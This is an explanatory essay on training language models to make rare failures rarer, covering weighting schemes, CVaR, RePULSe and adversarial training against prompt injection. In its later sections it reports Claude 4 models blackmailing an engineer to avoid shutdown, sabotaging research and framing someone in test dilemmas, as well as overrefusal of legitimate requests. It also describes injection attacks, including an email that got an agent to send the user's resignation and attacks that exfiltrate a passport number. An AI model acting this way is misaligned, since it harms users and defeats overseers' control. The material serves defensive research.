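Training against unrealistic failures may suppress text that the model would never have produced and leave its real failures unchanged. Making a particular output less likely directly reduces the failure rate by at most that output's probability. If 1,000 steered rants have a combined probability of one in $10^{20}$ under the policy, eliminating them all has almost no direct effect. The training helps only if the model generalizes from the rants to its real insults.

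The same is true to some extent of real failures, since any particular answer of a few hundred words is extremely improbable. But a polite recipe that ends in an insult resembles the next such recipe much more than a page of swearing does. Training on the polite recipe gives the model an example of where its good answers go wrong.

This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result, because Xun and colleagues never trained a model to avoid the failures they sampled. Wang and colleagues' results support it only partly, because in their worst-performing datasets the rejected answers came from the model itself and only the preferred ones came from elsewhere. A model might also learn "don't swear at users" equally well from crude examples. A developer can test this on a behavior common enough to measure by training one copy of the policy on real failures and another on crude ones.

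Developers can get more realistic failures from a system prompt if they don't choose the prompt by success rate alone. Xun and colleagues also considered how probable each failure was under the original policy, without the system prompt. For a task about dashes in a book review, the prompt with the highest success rate told the model to use them as section markers. It worked 99% of the time but scored 33 for realism, where lower is better. The prompt they chose by also considering probability asked for dashes within normal prose, worked 17% of the time and scored 16. Calculating that probability takes one inference per failure, so a developer could also use it to discard the least realistic examples.

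Mixing several prompts improved coverage, and blending the sampler's next-token probabilities with the policy's improved both scores. Accepting a lower success rate helped fine-tuning even more. When Xun and colleagues lowered the required rate from 10% to 1%, both of fine-tuning's average scores improved by more than half at a budget of about 500,000 inferences. A sampler that fails once in 100 rollouts still produces failures 1,000 times as often as a policy that fails once in 100,000.

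## Giving failures more weight in training

Once a developer has a proposal model that fails often, they can use its failures in training, but they have to decide how much weight to give each one. Importance weighting, the usual statistical method, makes the update more precise but doesn't make the failure rate fall faster on average. The developer has to change the training objective to do that.

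### Importance weights in the update

Suppose the policy insults the user in one of every 10,000 pancake recipes, and a proposal model does so in one of every ten. The developer draws 1,000 rollouts from one of the two models. An insult from the proposal model gets an importance weight of 0.001, because the policy is a thousand times less likely to produce it.

| Source of the 1,000 rollouts | Expected insults | Weight of each | Expected total weight | Relative error |
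|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Proposal model | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected total weight is the same whether we sample from the policy or the proposal model, so the average push against insults is the same too. When we sample from the policy, about nine batches in ten contain no insult, and most of the others push ten times too hard. Sampling from the proposal model makes every batch push about as hard as it should, at least in the ideal case where that model makes all insults more likely by the same factor. But the correct push is still tiny, and the failure rate still falls only as $1/t$.

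Researchers first used this technique for rare events that the learner doesn't control. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses it to evaluate a fixed policy accurately in problems with rare events, such as link failures in a computer network. The simulator produces the rare event at a rate $\hat\varepsilon$ that is higher than the true rate $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm multiplies what it learns from each event by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$. The algorithm also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ during the run so that events occur in proportion to how much they affect the long-run reward.

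*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) applied the idea to training and dropped the assumption that the developer knows which events matter. Its method learns a distribution over simulator settings, such as wind conditions for a helicopter, that makes the estimate of the policy's gradient as precise as possible. In an earlier workshop version, *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, the method clearly outperformed ordinary policy gradient on a simulated robot arm and on several variants of a task in which a car must climb a hill.

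Weighting gusts by their true frequency makes sense because a helicopter pilot can't make them rarer. But a language model produces its own insults, and the developer wants to eliminate them however rare they already are. The oven question is more like the gusts, because users decide how often to ask it. Even so, a developer who adds extra oven questions to the training set and then weights them back down to one in 500,000 would lose most of the benefit of adding them.

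### Lowering the logarithm of the failure rate

Ordinary training lowers the failure rate $p$, but it could lower $\log p$ instead. If $F$ is the set of all failures for a prompt, $p$ is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over $F$, and

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\sum_{y\in F}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The fraction $\pi(y\mid x)/p$ is the probability of output $y$ given that the rollout is a failure, so the right-hand side is the average gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own failures. If a developer samples failures in proportion to how often the policy produces them, and lowers the log-probability of each with the same step size, training follows the ordinary gradient divided by $p$.

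The change to the code is small. In the example above, each of the proposal model's 100 insults has a weight of 0.001, which the developer divides by 1,000, so each insult counts for a millionth of the update. To lower the logarithm instead, the developer divides each insult's weight by the total weight of all the insults, so each counts for a hundredth.

In the two-outcome case, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, which is close to 1 for any rare failure. Each unit of training then lowers $z$ by about 1, which gives

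$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx -p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t)\approx p(0)\,e^{-t}$$

Every tenfold reduction now takes about 2.3 units of training. Going from 1% to one in a million takes about nine units, compared with 999,900 when training lowers $p$ itself.

This doesn't yet save any rollouts. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and each update uses one failure. Going from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes only 23 updates, but finding those 23 failures by sampling from the policy takes about 9 million rollouts, and the next tenfold reduction takes 90 million. A proposal model that fails once in ten rollouts would supply 23 failures from about 230. The developer needs both the new objective and the proposal model:

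| What training lowers | Rollouts from the policy | Rollouts from a proposal model |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Tiny push on average, mostly noise | Tiny push on average, little noise |
| $\log p$ | Strong push, but failures are hard to find | Strong push, and failures are easy to find |

The bottom-right cell works fully only if the proposal model's failures match the policy's. The required distribution is also the ideal one for measuring the failure rate, and Angell and colleagues note that sampling from it is generally intractable. The earlier proposal model produced hardly any kitchen insults, although these made up half of the policy's insults. If the developer ignores the importance weights, training eliminates only the cooking insults, so the failure rate falls by half and then stalls, unless the model generalizes from one kind to the other. Keeping the weights is correct on average, but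 the occasional kitchen insult then dominates its batch.

### The same idea for rare successes

The best evidence that the logarithm helps real models comes from the opposite problem, making rare successes more common. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend an earlier method, MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate when every rollout either succeeds or fails. Their version, TailRL, handles graded rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold $\tau$ as its own definition of success:

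$$J(\theta;x)=\int_0^1\log\Pr\big(r(x,y)>\tau\big)\,d\tau$$

The gradient for each threshold is the ordinary one divided by the probability of exceeding it, so rarely reached rewards count for more.

In one experiment, a model had to find the shortest path through a maze, starting from success rates between about 1% and 0.01%. At the low end of this range, the model learned reliably with TailRL but not with GRPO or a standard variant of REINFORCE. In another experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote programs to run faster. With the two standard methods, it learned to copy the input, which is safe but gives no speedup. The programs it wrote after TailRL training failed their tests more often, but they earned a mean reward of 2.92, compared with 1 for copying.

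TailRL can't multiply the signal by $1/p$ when $p$ is very small, because it samples only from the policy. Ramasubramanian and colleagues show that with $N$ rollouts per prompt, the multiplier is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

This multiplier is at most $N$. For a one-in-a-million outcome and 16 rollouts, it is 16 instead of a million.

To use the method against a rare failure, such as insulting a user, the developer also has to lower the logarithm of the failure rate. Treating "no insult" as success doesn't work, because a policy that insults one user in a million has a success rate of 99.9999%, and dividing the gradient by that barely changes it. Lowering the logarithm of the failure rate makes training less stable, because the multiplier keeps growing as the failure becomes rarer, whereas the multiplier for a rare success shrinks toward 1 as the success becomes common.

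### What the stronger push costs

$\log p$ has no lower limit. Ordinary training pushes less against a failure as it becomes rarer, but training to reduce $\log p$ pushes as hard when the failure's probability is one in a billion as when it is one in a hundred. This changes parameters that the model also uses for its good answers, so it can make those answers worse long after the failure has stopped mattering. The developer has to decide when to stop, or give the $\log p$ term a small weight relative to the ordinary reward.

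Judging errors also matter more. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, as in the previous section. Training then lowers the logarithm of the rate of flagged answers, nearly all of which are good when failures are very rare. If the false alarms are random, their effects roughly cancel, but they weaken the push against real failures, leaving it roughly proportional to $p$. The failure rate therefore follows the $1/t$ law again, though about 900 times faster than before. Reducing it from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes about 1,000 units of training, compared with 900,000 without the extra weight and 2.3 with a perfect judge. A second judge that removes most of the false alarms would recover much of the lost speed.

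With a KL penalty, pushing the failure rate below the floor described earlier always costs some penalized reward, but the loss can be very small. Zhao and colleagues show that a policy's shortfall in penalized reward equals the penalty coefficient times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. If a developer could remove the failures from the ideal policy and leave the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged, the shortfall would be

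$$-\beta\log(1-p_\star)\approx\beta\,p_\star$$

where $p_\star$ is the ideal policy's failure rate. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$ and a floor of 1.4 in 10,000, this is 0.00007 points. A noticeable drop in reward therefore means that training has also changed other outputs. Negative gradients are known to do this.

### Making bad outputs cost more

A developer can try to get the same effect without a proposal model by changing the reward. For example, training can replace the reward $r$ with

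$$r'=r-c\,e^{-\lambda r}$$

where $c$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. High rewards hardly change, while low ones become much lower.

In the two-outcome case, this multiplies the push by a constant, so the failure rate still falls as $1/t$. To match the $\log p$ objective, an insult with a probability of one in a million would need a penalty of about a million points. The average push would then match, but 99.9% of batches of 1,024 rollouts would contain no insult, and a batch that did contain one would produce an enormous update unless the algorithm clipped or normalized it.

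Zhao and colleagues show that lowering the probability of failures sampled from the policy is equivalent, on average, to subtracting a penalty divided by the prompt's failure rate. A simple reward transformation leaves out that division, so its penalty doesn't grow as failures become rarer.

They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from every output below a threshold. The penalty worked better when this threshold was looser than the one they used to count bad outputs, even though it then also applied to milder faults. They suspect that the model generalized from the milder faults to the worse ones. This favors penalizing rude recipes as well as openly insulting ones, because rude ones will appear far more often in training.

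### Optimizing the worst outcomes

Another approach ignores the good rollouts altogether. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid R\le q_\alpha\big]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the reward that a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes don't exceed. With 1,000 rollouts and $\alpha=1\%$, CVaR is the average of the ten worst. The corresponding policy gradient uses only those ten, and weights each by how far it falls below the threshold:

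$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q_\alpha}(R_i-q_\alpha)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts in the batch.

CVaR works well when failures make up a good part of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If the policy insults one user in a million and $\alpha$ is 1%, only one in 10,000 of the worst outcomes is an insult. The rest are clumsy or incomplete recipes, and training mostly improves those. In the two-outcome case, CVaR multiplies the push against failures by $1/\alpha$, here 100, whereas the $\log p$ objective would multiply it by a million.

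Choosing a much smaller $\alpha$ creates two new problems. First, a batch needs at least $1/\alpha$ rollouts to contain even one from the worst fraction. Second, if $\alpha$ is smaller than the failure rate, the worst fraction contains only failures. If they all earn the same reward, none falls below the threshold and the gradient is zero, even though nearly all the other rollouts are good. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) calls this disregard for good outcomes "blindness to success".

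*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that such blindness can stop learning altogether and proposes two changes to training. The first is to start with all outcomes and gradually narrow to the worst ones. The second is to deliberately sample difficult conditions so that bad outcomes come up more often. This second change requires a setting that the developer can adjust to make conditions harder, and Zhao and colleagues note that a language model answering a fixed prompt has no such setting.

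Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the gradual narrowing to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm at first trains on every rollout in a batch, and later on only the worst. They tested it on three tasks in which the model continues a text, sometimes a negative or toxic one, as positively or politely as possible. On film reviews with the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 with their method. On the other two tasks, their method also reduced toxicity more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same pattern.

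For the film reviews, they report keeping the worst 20% to 40% of rollouts, which would make the push against a one-in-a-million failure at most five times stronger. They also ranked rollouts from different prompts together, so many of the worst ones probably came from prompts that invited a bad answer. The method may therefore work better on failures like the wrong oven temperature than on the pancake insult, provided the batch contains the right question.

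A developer also has to choose $\alpha$ before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid this by training one policy that takes $\alpha$ as an additional input, so that an operator can make it more or less cautious later. They use a different but equivalent formula for CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

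The best $\eta$ is the threshold $q_\alpha$. A small network learns to predict it for each prompt and each $\alpha$, so training doesn't have to rank the rollouts.

They trained the policy at levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. On a safety task with the 70-million-parameter model Pythia, it did about as well as separate policies trained for each level. These are the average safety scores, where higher is better:

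| Policy | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On this task, concentrating on the worst tenth of answers greatly improved them without lowering the broader average. On film reviews, however, the policy trained on the worst 10% had an average score of 0.79 across the worst 80% of answers, compared with 0.89 for the policy trained on the worst 90%. Liu and colleagues present the method as a defense against rare but severe failures, but even their strictest training level covers one answer in ten. If one answer in a million were a failure, this would strengthen the training signal against it only tenfold.

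### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues developed RePULSe to combine a stronger push with a proposal model that keeps finding failures as the policy improves. It is the method that did best in the DistilGPT2 experiment described earlier. It first defines a target distribution that makes bad outputs much more likely while still favoring those that the policy might actually produce:

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

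Suppose the pancake insult has a probability of one in a million and scores 10 points below every other answer. It makes up about 2% of the target distribution with $\lambda=1$ and 99.8% with $\lambda=2$. The researchers also considered a target that keeps only outputs below a reward threshold, in the policy's own proportions. That target gives the exact gradient of $\log p$, but it worked less well, probably because the proposal model learns nothing from a batch with no outputs below the threshold. The exponential target still favors the worse answers in such a batch.

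Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample several answers per prompt from the proposal model, a second language model that can start as a copy of the policy.
2. Score the answers and weight each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal model, rescaling the weights so that they sum to one for each prompt.
3. Use the weighted answers to move the proposal model closer to the target.
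4. Sample another set of answers from the policy and compute the ordinary REINFORCE update.
5. Update the policy with the sum of the ordinary update and a push against the weighted answers from the proposal model.

The policy therefore moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-c\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The best values of $c$ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values lowered the average reward too much, and smaller ones left more bad outputs.

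The proposal model is trained to minimize the KL divergence from the target to itself, the same direction that PosteriorBench uses to measure coverage, so finding one reliable insult isn't enough. A simpler training method with the same average gradient did worse in the more realistic experiments. When all the samples for a prompt were identical, this method made that answer even more likely, and the proposal model could get stuck on it.

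The researchers first tried the more obvious method of applying REINFORCE to the bad answers, with those answers' average reward as the baseline. It failed badly. If the proposal model produces an insult that scores −10 and a rude answer that scores −8, the baseline is −9, so training makes the rude answer more likely. Lowering the probability of all the bad answers avoids this problem.

RePULSe has a related weakness. Because the weights for each prompt sum to one, every training step makes some sampled answer less likely, even if all of them are good. The proposal model gave harmful answers to harmful requests but tended toward nonsense on ordinary ones, which suggests that this happens in practice. Nonsense earns a low reward, but suppressing it does little to prevent a fluent recipe that ends in an insult.

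### How well RePULSe works

The DistilGPT2 experiment had no KL penalty. By the end, the policy produced repetitive phrases like "member member", and the proposal model had learned to replace the second word with a vulgar one. Adding weak KL penalties hardly changed the results. With a strong penalty, the policy's outputs became more natural, and RePULSe made bad words less probable than reward transformations did at a similar penalized reward.

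Two more realistic experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and requests designed to elicit harm:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
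| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe samples twice as many answers per update as the other methods, half of them from the proposal model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. They compared it with PPO, plain REINFORCE, REINFORCE with transformed rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the policy as its own proposal model.

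RePULSe gave the best trade-off between average penalized reward and the probability of a bad output with the larger model, but with the smaller one its advantage appeared only at the lowest probabilities of bad output. Its lead was larger when all the methods made the same number of updates. The most informative comparison is with the version that had no separate proposal model, because both lower the probability of bad answers in the same way and differ only in where they get those answers.

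The researchers also attacked the trained models on ten test prompts. An algorithm added ten tokens to the end of each prompt and adjusted them over 250 steps to elicit a chosen harmful reply. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 sampled answers scored below the reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate with both models. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with only ten prompts, one additional success raises a run's rate by ten percentage points.

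The failures in these experiments were also fairly common, probably around one in 10,000 outputs for the smaller model and a few in 1,000 for the larger one. These estimates are based on the researchers' alternative measure, CVaR, which they calculated over the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's outputs and the worst 0.3% of the larger model's. They chose these percentages because the outputs were about as bad as those below the thresholds. The researchers also used the same reward model for training and for identifying bad test outputs, so the results can't show whether RePULSe reduces failures that the reward model misses.

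Halving the number of policy updates did little harm because training was nearly complete. Zhao and colleagues chose strong KL penalties partly so that the models would converge with limited computing power. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat methods that trained for equally many passes through the prompts, but it fell far behind methods that trained for twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to catch up eventually, but they lacked the computing power to test this. RePULSe therefore looks more suitable for the end of training, when ordinary updates no longer achieve much.

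The policy may hardly ever fail by then, so a proposal model that starts as a copy of it may find too few failures to learn from. Most of the trained samplers in PosteriorBench had this problem on the rarest tasks. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) searched for rare catastrophic failures in simulated driving and humanoid control by learning how related but less robust agents fail. It found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than ordinary testing. Similarly, it might help to start the proposal model from an earlier version of the policy that fails more often, although RePULSe's published experiments don't test this.

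The proposal model is also dangerous, because its training rewards harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could cause serious harm if someone released, stole or misused it. It becomes less harmful as the policy improves, and anyone with the policy's weights and a reward model could build something similar by training on the negated reward. Still, a developer who uses this method on a powerful model has to protect the proposal model as well as the policy, and the proposal model behaves worse.

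## Adding adversarial prompts to the training mix

A proposal model looks for bad answers to the prompts it receives, so it is unlikely to find the wrong oven temperature if no training prompt asks for one in Roman numerals. When a failure is common in a rare context, as this one is, the developer can add more prompts with that context to the training set.

Divide everything users ask into contexts. If context $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of all queries, and the model fails in a fraction $p_c$ of those, the overall failure rate is

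$$p=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Suppose one query in 100,000 asks for a cooking quantity in Roman numerals, and the model gets half of them wrong. These queries add 5 in a million to the overall failure rate. A run of 1,000 updates with 128 prompts each would contain about one of them. If the developer raises their share to 1%, without changing the algorithm, the run contains 1,280, and training starts with a thousand times as many failures to learn from. Group-relative training works especially well in this case because, at a failure rate of 50%, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones.

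In the two-outcome case, the push on a context's logit is multiplied by the context's share of the training prompts. Lowering the failure rate within the context from 50% to 1% takes about 108 units of training divided by that share, which is about 11 million units at the natural share and 11,000 at a share of 1%. This reduces what the context adds to the overall failure rate from 5 in a million to one in ten million. Reducing the rate of a pancake insult by the same amount would take nearly 10 million units, even if every training prompt asked for pancakes.

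### Safety training that covered only chat

A whole way of using a model can be rare in training even if it is common in deployment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose harmlessness training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When Anthropic tested the models as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

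The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They concluded that the gap was the main cause, and that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI. Their main evidence is that better safety data reduced the misbehavior and that further reinforcement learning didn't bring it back.

One simple remedy was to add tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing chat prompts with harmful requests, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. Models trained on a mix that included these prompts improved faster on the agent tests. The effect was small but significant, which suggests that the old prompts were too uniform in format as well as in content.

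The researchers also trained on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. About 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they generated the answers with an extra system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning and removed that prompt before training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, even when the prompts were close to the tests. But training on these near-copies did not improve scores on a separate automated audit.

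Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap between chat and tool use in five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools such as wire transfers or patient records. Fixed rules then checked each tool call for forbidden actions. These are the results under ordinary tool prompts:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
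|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions also named specific tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

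Differences between contexts persist in stronger models. *Prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in the material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts at such an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so the average must combine scenarios where the attack works easily with others where it rarely does.

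### Finding and filtering the prompts

A developer who knows of such a gap has to find prompts that expose it, choose the useful ones, decide how many to add, balance them with harmless prompts, retrain the model, and attack it again.

The prompts can come from human testers, attacker models or incidents. Anthropic reports that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Automated attackers compensate by producing more attacks, and they can find ones that people have missed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The model found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one case, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive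 instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI's attacker can try an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise its attempt. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so the developer has an advantage in searching for attacks. OpenAI can also feed techniques from real attacks into the same process. A developer should probably prioritize real incidents, since they show which contexts users actually encounter, and use an attacker model to produce variations on them.

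The first filter keeps prompts on which the current policy fails often enough to produce mixed groups, which contain both good and bad responses. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% failure rate produces a mixed group about a third of the time. OpenAI concentrates on attacks that currently succeed. If the policy fails every time, though, the groups are uniform again, and the developer needs to supply good answers first.

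*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind added adversarial prompts to Gemini's training. The team generated thousands of successful injections and placed them in varied conversations. To get good answers, they added a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information, then kept the responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. Because the model wrote these answers itself, they stayed close to its normal style, which reduced the risk of damaging other abilities. The team used the examples for supervised fine-tuning, alongside reinforcement learning, which didn't need the prepared answers.

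Another filter is whether the prompt has a clear right answer. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system instructions first, then those from developers, users and tools. They chose tasks that are easy without an attack, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and wrote a short program to grade each one. If the tasks could become difficult, an attacker might win by asking the model to count thousands of words, and training would then have little to do with conflicting instructions.

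Agents also need a filter for the repaired behavior. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method by Yin, Li and Wang that turns an agent's own failures into training examples. It selects examples that are secure and useful, avoid needless refusals, and have a valid action sequence throughout. If security were the only criterion, an agent that does nothing would look like a successful repair.

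### How much of the mix to use

The right share for each context depends on how many failures training needs and how many contexts the mix must include. If a developer knows of 50 rare contexts and gives each 1% of the prompts, they fill half the mix. At 0.1% each, they take up 5%, and each still appears 128 times in the example run. For a context that makes up one query in 100,000, that is a hundred times its natural frequency. The developer can start at 0.1%, measure the failure rate within each context, and increase the share of those that improve slowly.

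Oversampling the Roman numerals does little harm beyond taking up that space, because the right temperature is the same however often people ask for it. Oversampling attacks can teach the model to refuse honest users if it can't reliably tell the two apart. Suppose a certain wording is 100 times as likely in an attack as in an honest request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, only 1% of the requests with that wording are attacks. In a training mix where one prompt in ten is an attack, 92% of them are. If refusing an honest user and obeying an attacker reduce the reward equally, the best policy in training is to refuse every request with that wording. In deployment, 99 out of 100 of those refusals would go to honest users.

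The developer can correct this by adding harmless prompts with the same suspicious wording and rewarding the model for helping. Matching the real odds would take 99 of these prompts for every attack. But if obeying an attacker and refusing an honest user carry equal penalties, helping becomes the better policy once honest prompts with that wording outnumber attacks. If obeying an attacker is much worse, the developer can penalize it more heavily and keep the two kinds of prompts balanced.

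In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) retrained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters, with and without harmless prompts that look harmful. Removing these prompts raised the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused on the XSTest benchmark from 10% to 19%, while its safety score on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose only from 97% to 99%. Removing the general helpfulness data instead lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 56% to 51% and raised wrong refusals from 10% to 14%.

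Released models differ in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones on sensitive subjects, each run ten times. Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests and completed 99.8% of the permitted ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92% of the malicious requests but completed only 92% of the permitted ones. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it noted that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate work. The company doesn't attribute this to a particular training mix, but the test shows why a refusal rate for malicious requests means little without the completion rate for permitted ones.

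### Attacks that keep up with the model

A fixed set of adversarial prompts becomes less useful as training succeeds, because fewer groups contain a failure. The developer can restore the signal by finding new prompts on which the model still fails.

Guo and colleagues did this at every training step. Their attacker is a fixed model without safety guardrails. It receives a task, writes a conflicting message, and tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini. It then revises the message based on the result, within a limited number of attempts, and the final version becomes the training prompt. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks become harder because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

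The average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This second result is better evidence because people could try things that the automated attacker had not. The training mix included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and the score on a separate test for needless refusals barely changed, from 91% to 90%.

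The model did get worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66% on questions typical of ChatGPT, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Scores on science and mathematics tests held steady. Guo and colleagues had mixed in a small set of other tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect these abilities. A larger set might have protected conversation better, though they don't report testing this. They call the losses "slight", but a developer would be accepting them across all ordinary queries to fix failures in a small minority.

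*Self-play* trains the attacker as well as the defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model alternates between writing attacks and answering them, and a reward model determines which role wins. Across five Llama and Qwen models, this method, Self-RedTeam, produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse by one measure. Its best result on 14 benchmarks was a 95% improvement in safety for models already trained with human feedback.

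They also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every adversarial prompt safely. That condition is hard to meet because the attacker also learns on-policy. If it would write a Roman-numeral question only once in a million attempts, it may never learn that such questions work. Self-play can therefore stabilize while rare contexts remain unexplored, and the training curves would not show this. Starting the attacker from known incidents would reduce the risk.

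### Results against prompt injection

Google DeepMind's results show how much the apparent benefit of adversarial training can depend on the test. Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. None of the five tools in this test had appeared in the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

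They then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. Each attack was meant to make the model send the user's passport number to an outsider, by email or through a calendar event. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, first method | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
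| Ordinary language, second method | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Random-looking text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Resistance to random-looking text carried over fully to the unfamiliar tool, but resistance to the best attack in ordinary language hardly carried over. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than its predecessor, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this offset some of the benefit, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. The comparison can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of adversarial training.

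In the worst case, a warning placed after the untrusted material reduced the attack success rate far more than adversarial training did. It lowered the rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. A warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes do want to share private information with someone they trust.

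Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained with the attacks, scored 1392 on a public leaderboard, level with other top models. This makes a large loss unlikely, but a small one could go unnoticed unless the model is compared with a version trained without the attacks.

Anthropic used a similar method, rewarding Claude during reinforcement learning for recognizing and ignoring prompt injections in simulated web pages. An attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% of those on Claude Opus 4.5. Classifiers and other safeguards outside the model lowered the Opus 4.5 rate to 1.4%, so they again provided much of the protection.

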